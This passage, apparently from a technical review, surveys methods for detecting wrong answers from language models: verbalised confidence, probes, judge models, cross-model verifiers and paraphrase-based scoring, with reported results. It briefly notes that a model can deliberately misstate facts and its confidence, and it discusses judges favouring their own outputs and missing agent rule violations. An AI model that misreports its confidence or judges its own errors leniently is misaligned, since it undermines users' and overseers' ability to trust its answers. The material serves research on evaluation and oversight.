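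P(True) needs the probability of a token, but a similar score can be obtained from text alone. BSDetector, one of the methods that Wang and Zhang compare, asks the model whether its answer is correct and scores the replies "correct", "not sure" and "incorrect" as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then combines this score with the agreement among sampled answers.

### Confidence stated in numbers or words

Many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, so users cannot compute the average log-probability, token entropy or P(True). Verbalised confidence needs only text. The user prompts the model to give an answer and then state the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct, for example "Confidence: 0.78".

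Wang and Zhang compared four ways of asking a model for its confidence, using two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They took 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a text). In the simplest format, the model reasons step by step and then gives one number. In the second, it gives two candidate answers with a number for each. In the third, it gives several candidates plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. In the fourth, it uses phrases such as "I am not very sure", which Wang and Zhang converted to numbers with a fixed table. The figures below are averages over the models and question sets.

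| What the model states | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five answers | Calibration error, one answer | Calibration error, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Two candidates with numbers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities that add up to 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Phrases | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76 with five answers, and the third format did about as well with one. This may be because the third format makes the model compare rival answers before it assigns any numbers. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because each format was scored on the answers it produced, and these differed slightly in accuracy.

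The advantage was larger on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions can make a model repeat a wrong answer. A single response with confidence scores for several candidate answers had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. Verbalised confidence may therefore find some errors that sampling misses, although Wang and Zhang did not test consistent errors separately.

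The main objection to verbalised confidence is that a model may have learned how people express confidence without learning when its own answers are right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives two examples. In one, a model correctly named lignite as the type of coal that is brown and fibrous, but answered that it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In the other, the model answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such contradictions are. A second objection is that a model that misstates a fact on purpose can misstate its confidence too.

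### Overconfidence and the effect of later training

The averages in the table don't show how severe overconfidence can be on hard questions. Qwen3-4B was right on 26% of the HotpotQA questions, but its calibration error was 0.64 when it stated its confidence as a single number. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 0.91. Asking for probabilities that add up to 1 reduced the error to 0.20. GPT-5-mini was right on 62% of the questions and had a calibration error of 0.12 with a single number.

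Good calibration can be just as misleading on easy questions. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.01, but its AUROC was 0.68.

Token probabilities can also become less reliable during post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, but that a simple temperature change made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. At temperature 2, for example, a probability of 0.98 on one of two options becomes 0.88. With two options, changing the temperature keeps the order of the scores, so it corrects overconfidence without changing the AUROC.

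Choosing that temperature requires questions with known answers, and the correction works only where token probabilities are available. The evidence for it comes from models built in 2022, so a single temperature may no longer suffice.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. If the working ends with "so the target is KRAS G12D", the final answer only copies it, and its tokens will probably have probabilities near 1 even if the answer is wrong. The model's uncertainty may instead affect the probabilities of much earlier tokens, which also reflect uncertainty about wording. Verbalised confidence avoids this problem because the model can take its working into account. But Wang and Zhang had all four models reason step by step, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate.

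### Correcting stated confidence with more calls

SteerConf asks the same question under several instructions, which range from very cautious to very confident. The method rests on the idea that well-founded confidence should change little between them. Because these instructions are in the prompt that produces the answer, SteerConf is partly a perturbation-based method. Wang and Zhang give its score as

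$$C = \mu \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu} \times a,$$

in which $\mu$ is the average stated confidence, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $a$ the share of runs that produced the most common answer. Suppose that five instructions lead to confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and that four of the five answers agree. The average is 0.75, the spread reduces it to 0.61, and the disagreement reduces it further to 0.49. This takes five calls where plain verbalised confidence takes one.

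In its original tests, *SteerConf* (2025) raised the AUROC of GPT-3.5 on an object-counting task from 0.50 to 0.83. The newer models that Wang and Zhang tested leave less room for improvement. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC of all their methods, 0.826, but five ordinary samples with probabilities that add up to 1 reached 0.825, so most of the gain seems to come from asking several times rather than from the steering. SteerConf also had a higher calibration error than the ordinary samples, 0.16 against 0.09. The cautious instructions lowered GPT-5-mini's confidence so much that its calibration error on CoQA was 0.44, although 96% of its answers were right.

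DiNCo, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, addresses a different fault, which is that a model may express high confidence in several answers that can't all be true. It asks for confidence in rival answers as well and divides the confidence $c$ in the chosen answer by a total:

$$\frac{c}{\max\left(1,\; c+\sum_i w_i c_i\right)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in rival $i$. An entailment model sets the weight $w_i$, which is high if the rival contradicts the chosen answer and doesn't repeat another rival. If the stated confidence is 0.9 for G12C and 0.8 for G12D, and the weight is 1, the score for G12C falls to 0.9 divided by 1.7, or 0.53. DiNCo averages this score with self-consistency, so if four of five samples agree, the final score is 0.66.

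Wang and Zhang tested a version of DiNCo in which one call lists five candidates with their confidences and five ordinary samples supply the self-consistency, for a total of six calls plus the entailment checks. The average AUROC was 0.82 and the calibration error 0.13, again no better than five samples with probabilities that add up to 1. But they had simplified how DiNCo generates rival answers, so the original might do better.

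### Probes on the hidden state

A probe takes as input one or more hidden states, the lists of activations that a layer produces for each token. Probes differ mainly in the labels used to train them.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) connects this approach to sampling. Researchers sample several answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and train a probe to predict from a single run whether that entropy is high or low. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. The drawback is that consistent errors have low entropy, so the probe is trained to treat them as safe.

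Zhou and colleagues instead trained their probes on correctness labels, which a judge model assigned by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Each probe is a simple classifier, trained on 70% of the labelled answers and tested on the remaining 30%. The table gives the range of AUROC across their three models. Math is a set of mathematics problems. The probe in the last row reads the hidden state of the final token.

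| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.55–0.60 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.64–0.76 |
| LogTokU | 0.49–0.64 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.57–0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Probe on final token | 0.71–0.79 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.83 |

The probe has a clear advantage on TruthfulQA but almost none on TriviaQA, and the average log-probability needs no labels. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the hidden states of several tokens, which sometimes did better. But they tried several choices of tokens and reported the best one, so that result probably overstates how well averaging works.

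A probe that works on held-out questions from one set may still fail on a new kind of question. Kadavath and colleagues studied this with P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This score predicts whether the model can answer a question before it tries, and is trained on the share of sampled answers that are right. After training on TriviaQA alone, the score helped to identify which mathematics, story and coding questions the model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on them. Anyone who uses a probe on a new task therefore needs new labelled answers, at least to reset the threshold.

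Some recent work avoids correctness labels by using a fixed formula. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, measure how similar each token's hidden state at every layer is to its hidden state at the last layer. They smooth the resulting curve and find the layer $\tau$ where it bends most sharply. One score is 1 minus the variance of the similarity up to that layer, so it rewards stability. The other is the average slope from there to the last layer $L$. Since the last layer's similarity to itself is 1, the slopes add up to a simple expression:

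$$\text{slope score} = \frac{1-s_\tau}{L-\tau},$$

where $s_\tau$ is the similarity at the bend. The slope score is meant to capture how directly the model settles on a token, but a curve that wavers after the bend gets the same score as a straight one. The method averages the two scores for each token and then adds up the results, weighting each token by the attention it receives from one part of the last layer.

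On Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the combined score beat semantic entropy on all four question-answering sets. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy. Bu and colleagues report a run time of about one hour, compared with 25 hours for the sampling baseline. The baseline generated only five answers per question, which explains part of the difference, and the rest came from other processing. When they tested the two parts of the score separately for Qwen 7B on CoQA, the stability score had an AUROC of 0.51 and the slope score 0.47, but the combined score had 0.77. Two scores near chance can combine into a good one if their errors cancel, but this is unusual enough to warrant independent replication.

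### Confident errors from misleading context

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers. Zhou and colleagues tested how confidence changes when those documents are wrong. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but false context. Fanar 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B then answered each question 15 times without context, 15 times with correct context and 15 times with the false context. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

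The share of right answers per question clustered near 1 with correct context and near 0 with false context. The questions that went from mostly right without context to mostly wrong with false context are important because the model had shown that it knew the answer. Uncertainty should have risen on these questions, but the uncertainty score, calculated from the raw token scores in the most confident part of each answer, became lower and less spread out in all three models, especially Gemma. In a further test, the newer gpt-oss-20B's score stayed fairly stable, which is better than a fall but still does not help identify the wrong answers.

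This result is partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer only from the supplied sources. A model that repeated a false claim from those sources was following instructions, and its low uncertainty may have been justified as a measure of what the source said. But the score is misleading for a user who wants the truth, and systems that search for documents often include the same instruction.

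Probes might do better here, but the AUROC figures above don't show this because Zhou and colleagues developed their probes for questions without added context. The P(IK) results are somewhat more encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found that the score rose when the prompt contained relevant sources and changed appropriately when mathematics problems came with incorrect hints. A false document that reads like a reliable source is a harder test than an incorrect hint, and a system that relies on retrieved text still needs a separate check on that text.

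## Asking a judge model

Judge models assess the finished text of an answer, so they can check answers from any source, including models that return no token probabilities. The judge may be the model that gave the answer, as in P(True), but it is often a different model, which may make different mistakes.

### From prompt to verdict

A program first assembles a prompt for the judge. If the prompt contains only the question and the answer, the judge must rely on what it learned in training. The program can also include source documents for the judge to check the answer against, or the reasoning that the answering model wrote. That reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers who test detectors usually add a reference answer, which is rarely available in normal use.

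The prompt also defines what counts as correct and sets the form of the verdict. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tells the judge to return exactly one label and nothing else. It gives separate instructions for questions that have one answer, several answers or an ambiguous meaning. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) instead asks for a correctness score between 0 and 1.

A score is more useful than a label for ranking answers. With a yes-or-no label, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share of right answers that it passes. A judge that flags 70% of the wrong answers and passes 80% of the right ones has an AUROC of 0.75. If those rates are unsuitable, the user has no threshold to adjust.

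Finally, people label a sample of the same answers to check the judge. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. Agreement was only 88.3% in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

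Nearly all of this judge's errors were false alarms. For instance, it might reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. As a detector it would miss few wrong answers, but more than a quarter of its alarms would be false, which the agreement rate alone doesn't show.

### Why a judge can catch a consistent error, and when it can't

A judge that has learned that sotorasib targets G12C can reject the answer G12D after seeing it once, even if the model being tested gives that answer every time. A model may also detect its own errors somewhat better by assessing an answer than by checking whether it repeats that answer. On consistent errors, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 for P(True), whereas semantic entropy performed at about chance or worse.

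A judge is unlikely to catch an error if it has the same gap in its knowledge as the model that answered. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that hasn't learned the latest guidelines and so rates an outdated answer as the more accurate one.

Such gaps can be concentrated in one topic. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions or abstain, using judges' verdicts as rewards. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts abstained on 98% of new questions of this kind, although it got 94% of them right when "I don't know" was blocked. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem. A check against human labels can also miss such a gap unless it reports results by topic.

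Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. This bias is hard to measure, since a model may rank its own answers highly only because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer. If outside judges put an answer third on average and the model that wrote it puts it first, the bias is two places. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks only at wrong answers, and measures how much more often a judge prefers its own than a similarly poor one from a comparable model. This is more relevant to error detection, because a judge that is lenient towards its own wrong answers will miss errors.

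Using another model as the judge may not remove self-preference bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour models that are from their own family or behave similarly, and that self-preference is linked to the probability the judge assigns to the text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the judge's post-training data also affect self-preference. If judges are more lenient towards text to which they assign a high probability, a model judging its own answers will tend to be most lenient towards the errors it is most likely to repeat.

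A confident tone can also mislead a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 on the written judgment in a qualifying exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber, and the examiners' assessments showed that fluent, professional prose could hide serious logical errors. Another language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners' grades. Fluency is a plausible reason, but the difference alone doesn't establish that it is the cause.

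### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that tests a judge by altering the answers it grades. One model rewrites each answer, another checks the rewrite, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. The judge's score is the share of its verdicts that match the expected ones.

A label flip is a rewrite that should reverse the verdict. For the sotorasib question, it could change G12C to G12D. The other rewrites should leave the verdict unchanged. They paraphrase the text, make it longer or shorter while keeping the same facts, or change blank lines, spaces or indentation. The tool also submits identical copies to see whether the judge is consistent from run to run.

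Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average over the four judges on FORTRESS (misuse that threatens public safety), HarmBench (harmful content) and PERSUADE (school essays graded from 1 to 6). A dash means no result was listed.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | – |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
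| Layout (average of three changes) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter version | 73% | – | 48% |
| Identical copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |

The label flip matters most for error detection, because a judge that keeps the same verdict when a right answer becomes wrong will miss real errors. Verdicts on FORTRESS are mostly yes or no, so the 50% average is about what guessing would achieve.

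Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than changes of wording, but the essay results in the last row of the table are a reason for caution. The judges scored only 38% on identical copies of the essays, so their 43% after layout changes can't be attributed to the layout. An exact match on a six-point scale is also a strict standard. On essays written to match particular grades, the judges' average error was only 0.23 to 0.48 points. The HarmBench results support the conclusion better, but most tests used only about ten items, so a single verdict could move a judge's score by up to ten percentage points.

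No judge was best on every test. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on FORTRESS (79%) and HarmBench (74%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead on PERSUADE (53%). In another test, the judges graded records of AI agents at work, edited so that the agent either broke or followed the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 31% of the violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 25% of the compliant records. The best panel of three judges was 91% accurate, the same as GPT-4o alone. This test used Opus instead of Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score, which a user who stores only the score would not notice.

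These judges date from 2025 or earlier and were tested on harm and essay quality, not factual errors. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current judge would assess answers to factual questions, but anyone can run the same kinds of test on their own answers.

### Cross-model checking

The second model can answer the question itself instead of grading the first model's answer, and disagreement between the two models then marks that answer as possibly unreliable. *SAC3* (2023), an early version of this method, compared the original answer with several answers from a second model, the verifier, and also used reworded questions.

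Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, sample ten answers from each model at temperature 1. An entailment model rates every pairing of an answer $a_j$ from the first model with an answer $b_k$ from the verifier, and the disagreement score is

$$D_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} E(a_j, b_k),$$

where $m$ is ten and $E$ runs from 0 (no entailment) to 1 (full entailment). The same calculation within the first model's own answers gives $D_{\text{self}}$. A weighted average of the two can serve as the final score.

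One of their examples is the question of who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten answers and Chris Rea, the right answer, in one. $D_{\text{self}}$ was only 0.18. Mixtral 8x7B, the weaker model, named Rea all ten times, which raised $D_{\text{cross}}$ to 0.92.

Xue and colleagues also estimated the upper limit on detecting errors from self-agreement alone. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the full table of entailment ratings among a model's own answers, and the best existing scores nearly matched it. Better formulas for self-agreement could therefore improve detection only slightly, at least on the short factual questions they tested. Adding a verifier raised this limit, even when the verifier was weaker than the model it checked.

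With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the AUROC rose by up to about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. A weaker verifier helped most when the program used it on only some of the questions. Using it on more questions made detection worse, though still better than with self-agreement alone.

Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when $D_{\text{self}}$ falls between two thresholds. They accept the answer if $D_{\text{self}}$ is below the lower threshold and flag it if $D_{\text{self}}$ is above the upper one. This saves calls, but a consistent error has a $D_{\text{self}}$ near zero, so the program accepts it without calling the verifier. The song error could reach the verifier only because one sample in ten differed, and then only if the lower threshold was below 0.18. A user worried about consistent errors would also have to send the verifier some of the answers on which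 all samples agree.

The verifier can also check an answer without writing one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have it read the question and answer once and record the probability it gives each token of the answer. Their main score, cross-model perplexity, is 1 divided by the $T$-th root of the answer's probability under the verifier, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the verifier gives "KRAS" a probability of 0.9, and then gives "G12C" 0.9 and "G12D" 0.02, the score is 1.1 for "KRAS G12C" and 7.5 for "KRAS G12D". Only the verifier has to provide token probabilities, so an open model can check a model that returns only text.

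On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token entropy. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The choice of verifier made a large difference. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered TriviaQA questions without source passages, the AUROC was 0.94 with Llama 3 8B as the verifier but 0.74 with Qwen2.5 7B, below the 0.84 from the small model's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana also asked verifiers directly whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and found the verdicts far less informative than token probabilities. The explicit verdict may therefore be the wrong output to use from a small open verifier.

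Anyone with labelled answers can train a probe on the verifier's hidden states as it reads the answer. Tan and colleagues combined such a probe with one on the answering model. When they trained and tested on the same question set, this raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Strong verifiers helped much more than weak ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.84 or 0.85 with verifiers of 3 billion parameters, and to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B.

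Cross-model checking misses errors that both models make, and the financial exam results showed that two models can share more errors than chance would predict. In an exploratory test of other GPT and Claude models, Ding found the same for at least the two smaller of the three Claude models. Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and both may be right when a question has several correct answers, such as "Who played Spiderman?"

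### Judging with documents or from memory

A judge that receives source documents has to decide whether they support the answer, and it may be able to do this without already knowing the fact. In *Beyond Case Law*, two human raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.88). According to the paper, access to these materials made reliable grading feasible even without specialised legal expertise.

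There is less evidence that documents help a model in the same way. Gorbett and Jana tested two pairs of models on TriviaQA, with and without source passages. The table gives the AUROC of cross-model entropy, the verifier's average token entropy as it processes the answer. Qwen2.5 7B was the verifier in both pairs.

| Answering model | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.82 |
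| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The passages made almost no difference, but the answering models received them too. The small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 21% to 41%, so the verifier had different errors to detect in the two conditions. A fair test would keep the answers fixed and change only the judge's input. Token entropy also doesn't directly measure whether a passage supports an answer. A judge asked that question explicitly might benefit more from the passages, though a false document could mislead it as it can mislead the answering model.

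### When a judge supplies the correctness labels

Judge models also affect how good other detectors appear to be, because researchers use judges' labels to score those detectors. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 26 used a language model to label answers as right or wrong. Of the 61 papers with automated labels of any kind, only 14 checked them against human judgement. Tan and colleagues and Xue and colleagues, among others, calculated their AUROC figures from a judge's labels.

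Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived what label errors do to the AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, their formula simplifies to

$$A_{\text{reported}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (p+q-1)\left(A_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $q$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. For the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, $p$ is 0.99 and $q$ is 0.72, so the factor is 0.70. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.78, even though the judge agreed with humans on 88% of the answers.

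The damage also depends on how often the answering model is wrong. Suppose a judge labels 98% of right answers and 98% of wrong answers correctly. If half of all answers are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.88. If only 5% are wrong, it will appear to have 0.79. In a thousand answers, the judge would then correctly label 49 as wrong but also mislabel 19 right ones, which make up more than a quarter of its "wrong" labels. A judge accurate enough to test detectors on a weak model may therefore not be accurate enough for a strong one.

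Errors of this kind pull every detector's result towards 0.5 but don't change the ranking. The ranking can change if the label errors are related to a detector's score. Santilli and colleagues found this with labels based on word overlap with a reference answer. Some of these labels penalise long answers, and the probability of the whole answer also falls with length, so it looks like a better detector than it is. Detectors that measured only length did well under several such labels but came last under labels from judge models. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judge models, but warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector could inflate the result. A judge that shares the answering model's misconceptions could also make semantic entropy look better than it is, by labelling a repeated wrong answer as right. Including a reference answer in the judge's prompt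 reduces this risk.

Ilia and Aziz measured the effect by comparing automated labels with human ones for seven detectors on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Even with the labelling methods that matched humans best, the best detector in each test lost 0.04 AUROC on average, while the worst lost less than 0.01. The formula predicts that good detectors will lose more, but it doesn't predict the changes in ranking that they also found. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, verbalised confidence ranked first under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Under the better automated labels, it lost 0.11 on average and its average rank fell to 2.3.

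Differences of a few hundredths between detectors may therefore come from the labels. Ilia and Aziz advise against relying only on a judge's agreement with humans, because judges with similar agreement can rank detectors quite differently. They recommend having people label a sample and comparing AUROC under the human labels with AUROC under the judge's. In their tests, which had 100 labelled answers for each model and question set, a fairly small number of labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

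## Rewording or altering the prompt

Rewording a question adds no new knowledge, so like sampling it only tests whether the model's answers are consistent. A judge model can recognise an error by using knowledge that the answering model lacks. But rewording may change a wrong answer that the model would keep repeating if the question stayed the same. It needs only black-box access, because it changes only the text sent to the model.

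### The SPUQ procedure

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method of this kind, sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification.

1. The program sends the original prompt $x_0$ to the model and records the answer $y_0$.
2. It makes $k$ altered prompts. A language model can supply all $k$ paraphrases in one call. Alternatively, the program adds dummy tokens that carry no meaning, such as line breaks or extra question marks. It can also replace the system message, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", with a similar one or with none.
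3. It may also change the temperature for the altered prompts.
4. It sends each altered prompt to the model and records the answers $y_1$ to $y_k$.
5. It combines the answers into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The main version of the score is the weighted share of the other answers that agree with the original one:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = s(x_0, x_i).$$

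Here $s$ is the similarity of two texts. For yes-or-no answers it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The weight $w_i$ is smaller for paraphrases that differ a lot from the original question. Another version averages a confidence score, such as token probability or verbalised confidence, over all the runs instead of measuring agreement.

One of the test questions was "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%, which is wrong because Jay-Z is older. Resampling the same prompt would mostly repeat that answer. When Gao and colleagues tried four paraphrases, two led to "No" and two to "Yes", so the confidence score fell to 0.50, even though the model gave each of these answers a probability of at least 83%.

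Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two of Google's PaLM 2 models. On four question-answering datasets, SPUQ halved the expected calibration error on average compared with the baselines. On a summarisation task, ChatGPT's error was 0.21 with SPUQ and 0.41 with ordinary sampling. Most of the benefit came from the first five altered prompts, and paraphrasing gave the best calibration more often than the other two kinds of prompt change.

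These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are long out of date. Wang and Zhang have since included SPUQ in a comparison on newer ones. The halved error can't be credited to rewording alone, because Gao and colleagues chose the settings on 30 labelled examples, and the best settings for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA also raised the temperature. A higher temperature makes answers agree less often, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence whether or not the wording matters. However, SPUQ had the highest correlation between confidence and accuracy in most tests, so it probably ranked answers better too.

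### What rewording adds to resampling

Entropy can separate the effect of rewording from that of resampling. Let $p_i$ be the model's distribution over answers under wording $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions over $m$ wordings. The total entropy is $H(\bar p)$. The part within wordings is the average of the separate entropies, and the part between wordings is the remainder:

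$$H_{\text{between}} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i).$$

The table applies this to three imagined cases with two wordings of the sotorasib question, and to the Jay-Z question. The last row uses the five probabilities GPT-3 gave, assuming the remaining probability always went to the other answer.

| Answers | Total | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always G12C under one wording, always G12D under the other | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
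| Half G12C and half G12D under both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always G12D under both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jay-Z question, five wordings | 0.96 bits | 0.37 bits | 0.59 bits |

Resampling a single wording would give 0 bits in the first case and miss the problem. In the second case it would give the full 1 bit, so rewording adds nothing. In the third case, neither resampling nor rewording helps.

Separating disagreement within wordings from disagreement between them requires several answers to each wording. With only one answer per wording, the estimated disagreement within wordings is always 0, so all disagreement appears to come from the rewording. For example, if the model gives each of two answers half the time under both wordings, single answers to the two wordings will differ half the time. When they do, the calculation attributes a full bit of uncertainty to a rewording that had no effect.

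*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses rewording to capture epistemic uncertainty and repeated answers to capture aleatoric uncertainty. As with noise and temperature, these labels fit only loosely. If a model guesses evenly about sotorasib under every wording, all its uncertainty shows up in the repeated answers and would be labelled aleatoric, even if ignorance is the only cause.

For multiple-choice questions, the program can skip sampling if the interface returns a probability for each option. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) subtracts an option's probability under each paraphrase from 1, then takes either the average or the largest result. Across the five wordings of the Jay-Z question, the average for "No" is 0.39 and the largest is 0.94. The paper uses these scores to build a set of options meant to contain the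 right one at a chosen rate. It calls this version a partial extension of its main method, which uses hidden states and is more robust in the harder cases.

### Two later methods and their ablations

*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends semantic entropy to several wordings of a question. The method writes three paraphrases, samples eight answers to each and computes the entropy over the meanings of all 24 answers. It also groups answers differently, first merging identical answers, then those with very similar embeddings, then those that an entailment model matches, and finally reconsidering borderline pairs.

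Tong and colleagues tested the two changes separately, on 500 questions from each set. The table gives the AUROC.

| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | Rewording only | New grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage, Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3 14B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
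| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3 14B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Rewording alone improved detection in three settings and worsened it in three, while the new grouping method improved it in all six. With the new grouping, rewording raised the AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen3 14B without a passage and otherwise made little difference. Rewording alone may sometimes hurt because differently worded questions lead to differently worded answers, which a weak grouping method counts as disagreement. This suggests checking the grouping method before adding paraphrases to semantic entropy.

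Inv-Entropy, the method from Song and colleagues, keeps track of which question produced which answer. It takes the original question and nine paraphrases and measures how similar each pair of questions is, then does the same for the answers. From these similarities it calculates the outcome of a random walk with two steps. The walk starts at answer $i$ and moves to one of the answers, with similar answers more likely. From the question that produced that answer, it moves to one of the questions in the same way. If $p_i$ is the probability of arriving at the question that produced answer $i$, the score is

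$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose the ten questions form two sets of five, with a similarity of 1 within each set and 0 between them. If all the answers mean the same thing, every $p_i$ is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers agree within each set but differ between the sets, every $p_i$ is 0.2 and the score rises to 3.22. But if all ten questions are equally similar to one another, every $p_i$ is 0.1 whatever the answers are, so the score stays the same even when the answers disagree. The method therefore depends on paraphrases that differ from one another. This may be why Song and colleagues got better results from their own generator, which swaps or deletes keywords over several rounds, than from ChatGPT's paraphrases.

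Inv-Entropy, tested with GPT-3.5 Turbo and paraphrases from ChatGPT, had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 on five question sets, higher than seven earlier methods. It beat the best of them by 0.13 on MMLU but by only 0.01 to 0.05 on the other four sets, where the error margins were about 0.05. Removing the repeated answers lowered the AUROC most on MMLU, from 0.78 to 0.60.

Some of the baselines look suspiciously weak. Kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.36 on every set, although it did nearly as well as the best method in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Its scores may have been reversed, since they were consistently worse than chance. Semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on TriviaQA, far below its usual results on that set.

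### Changing the text around the question

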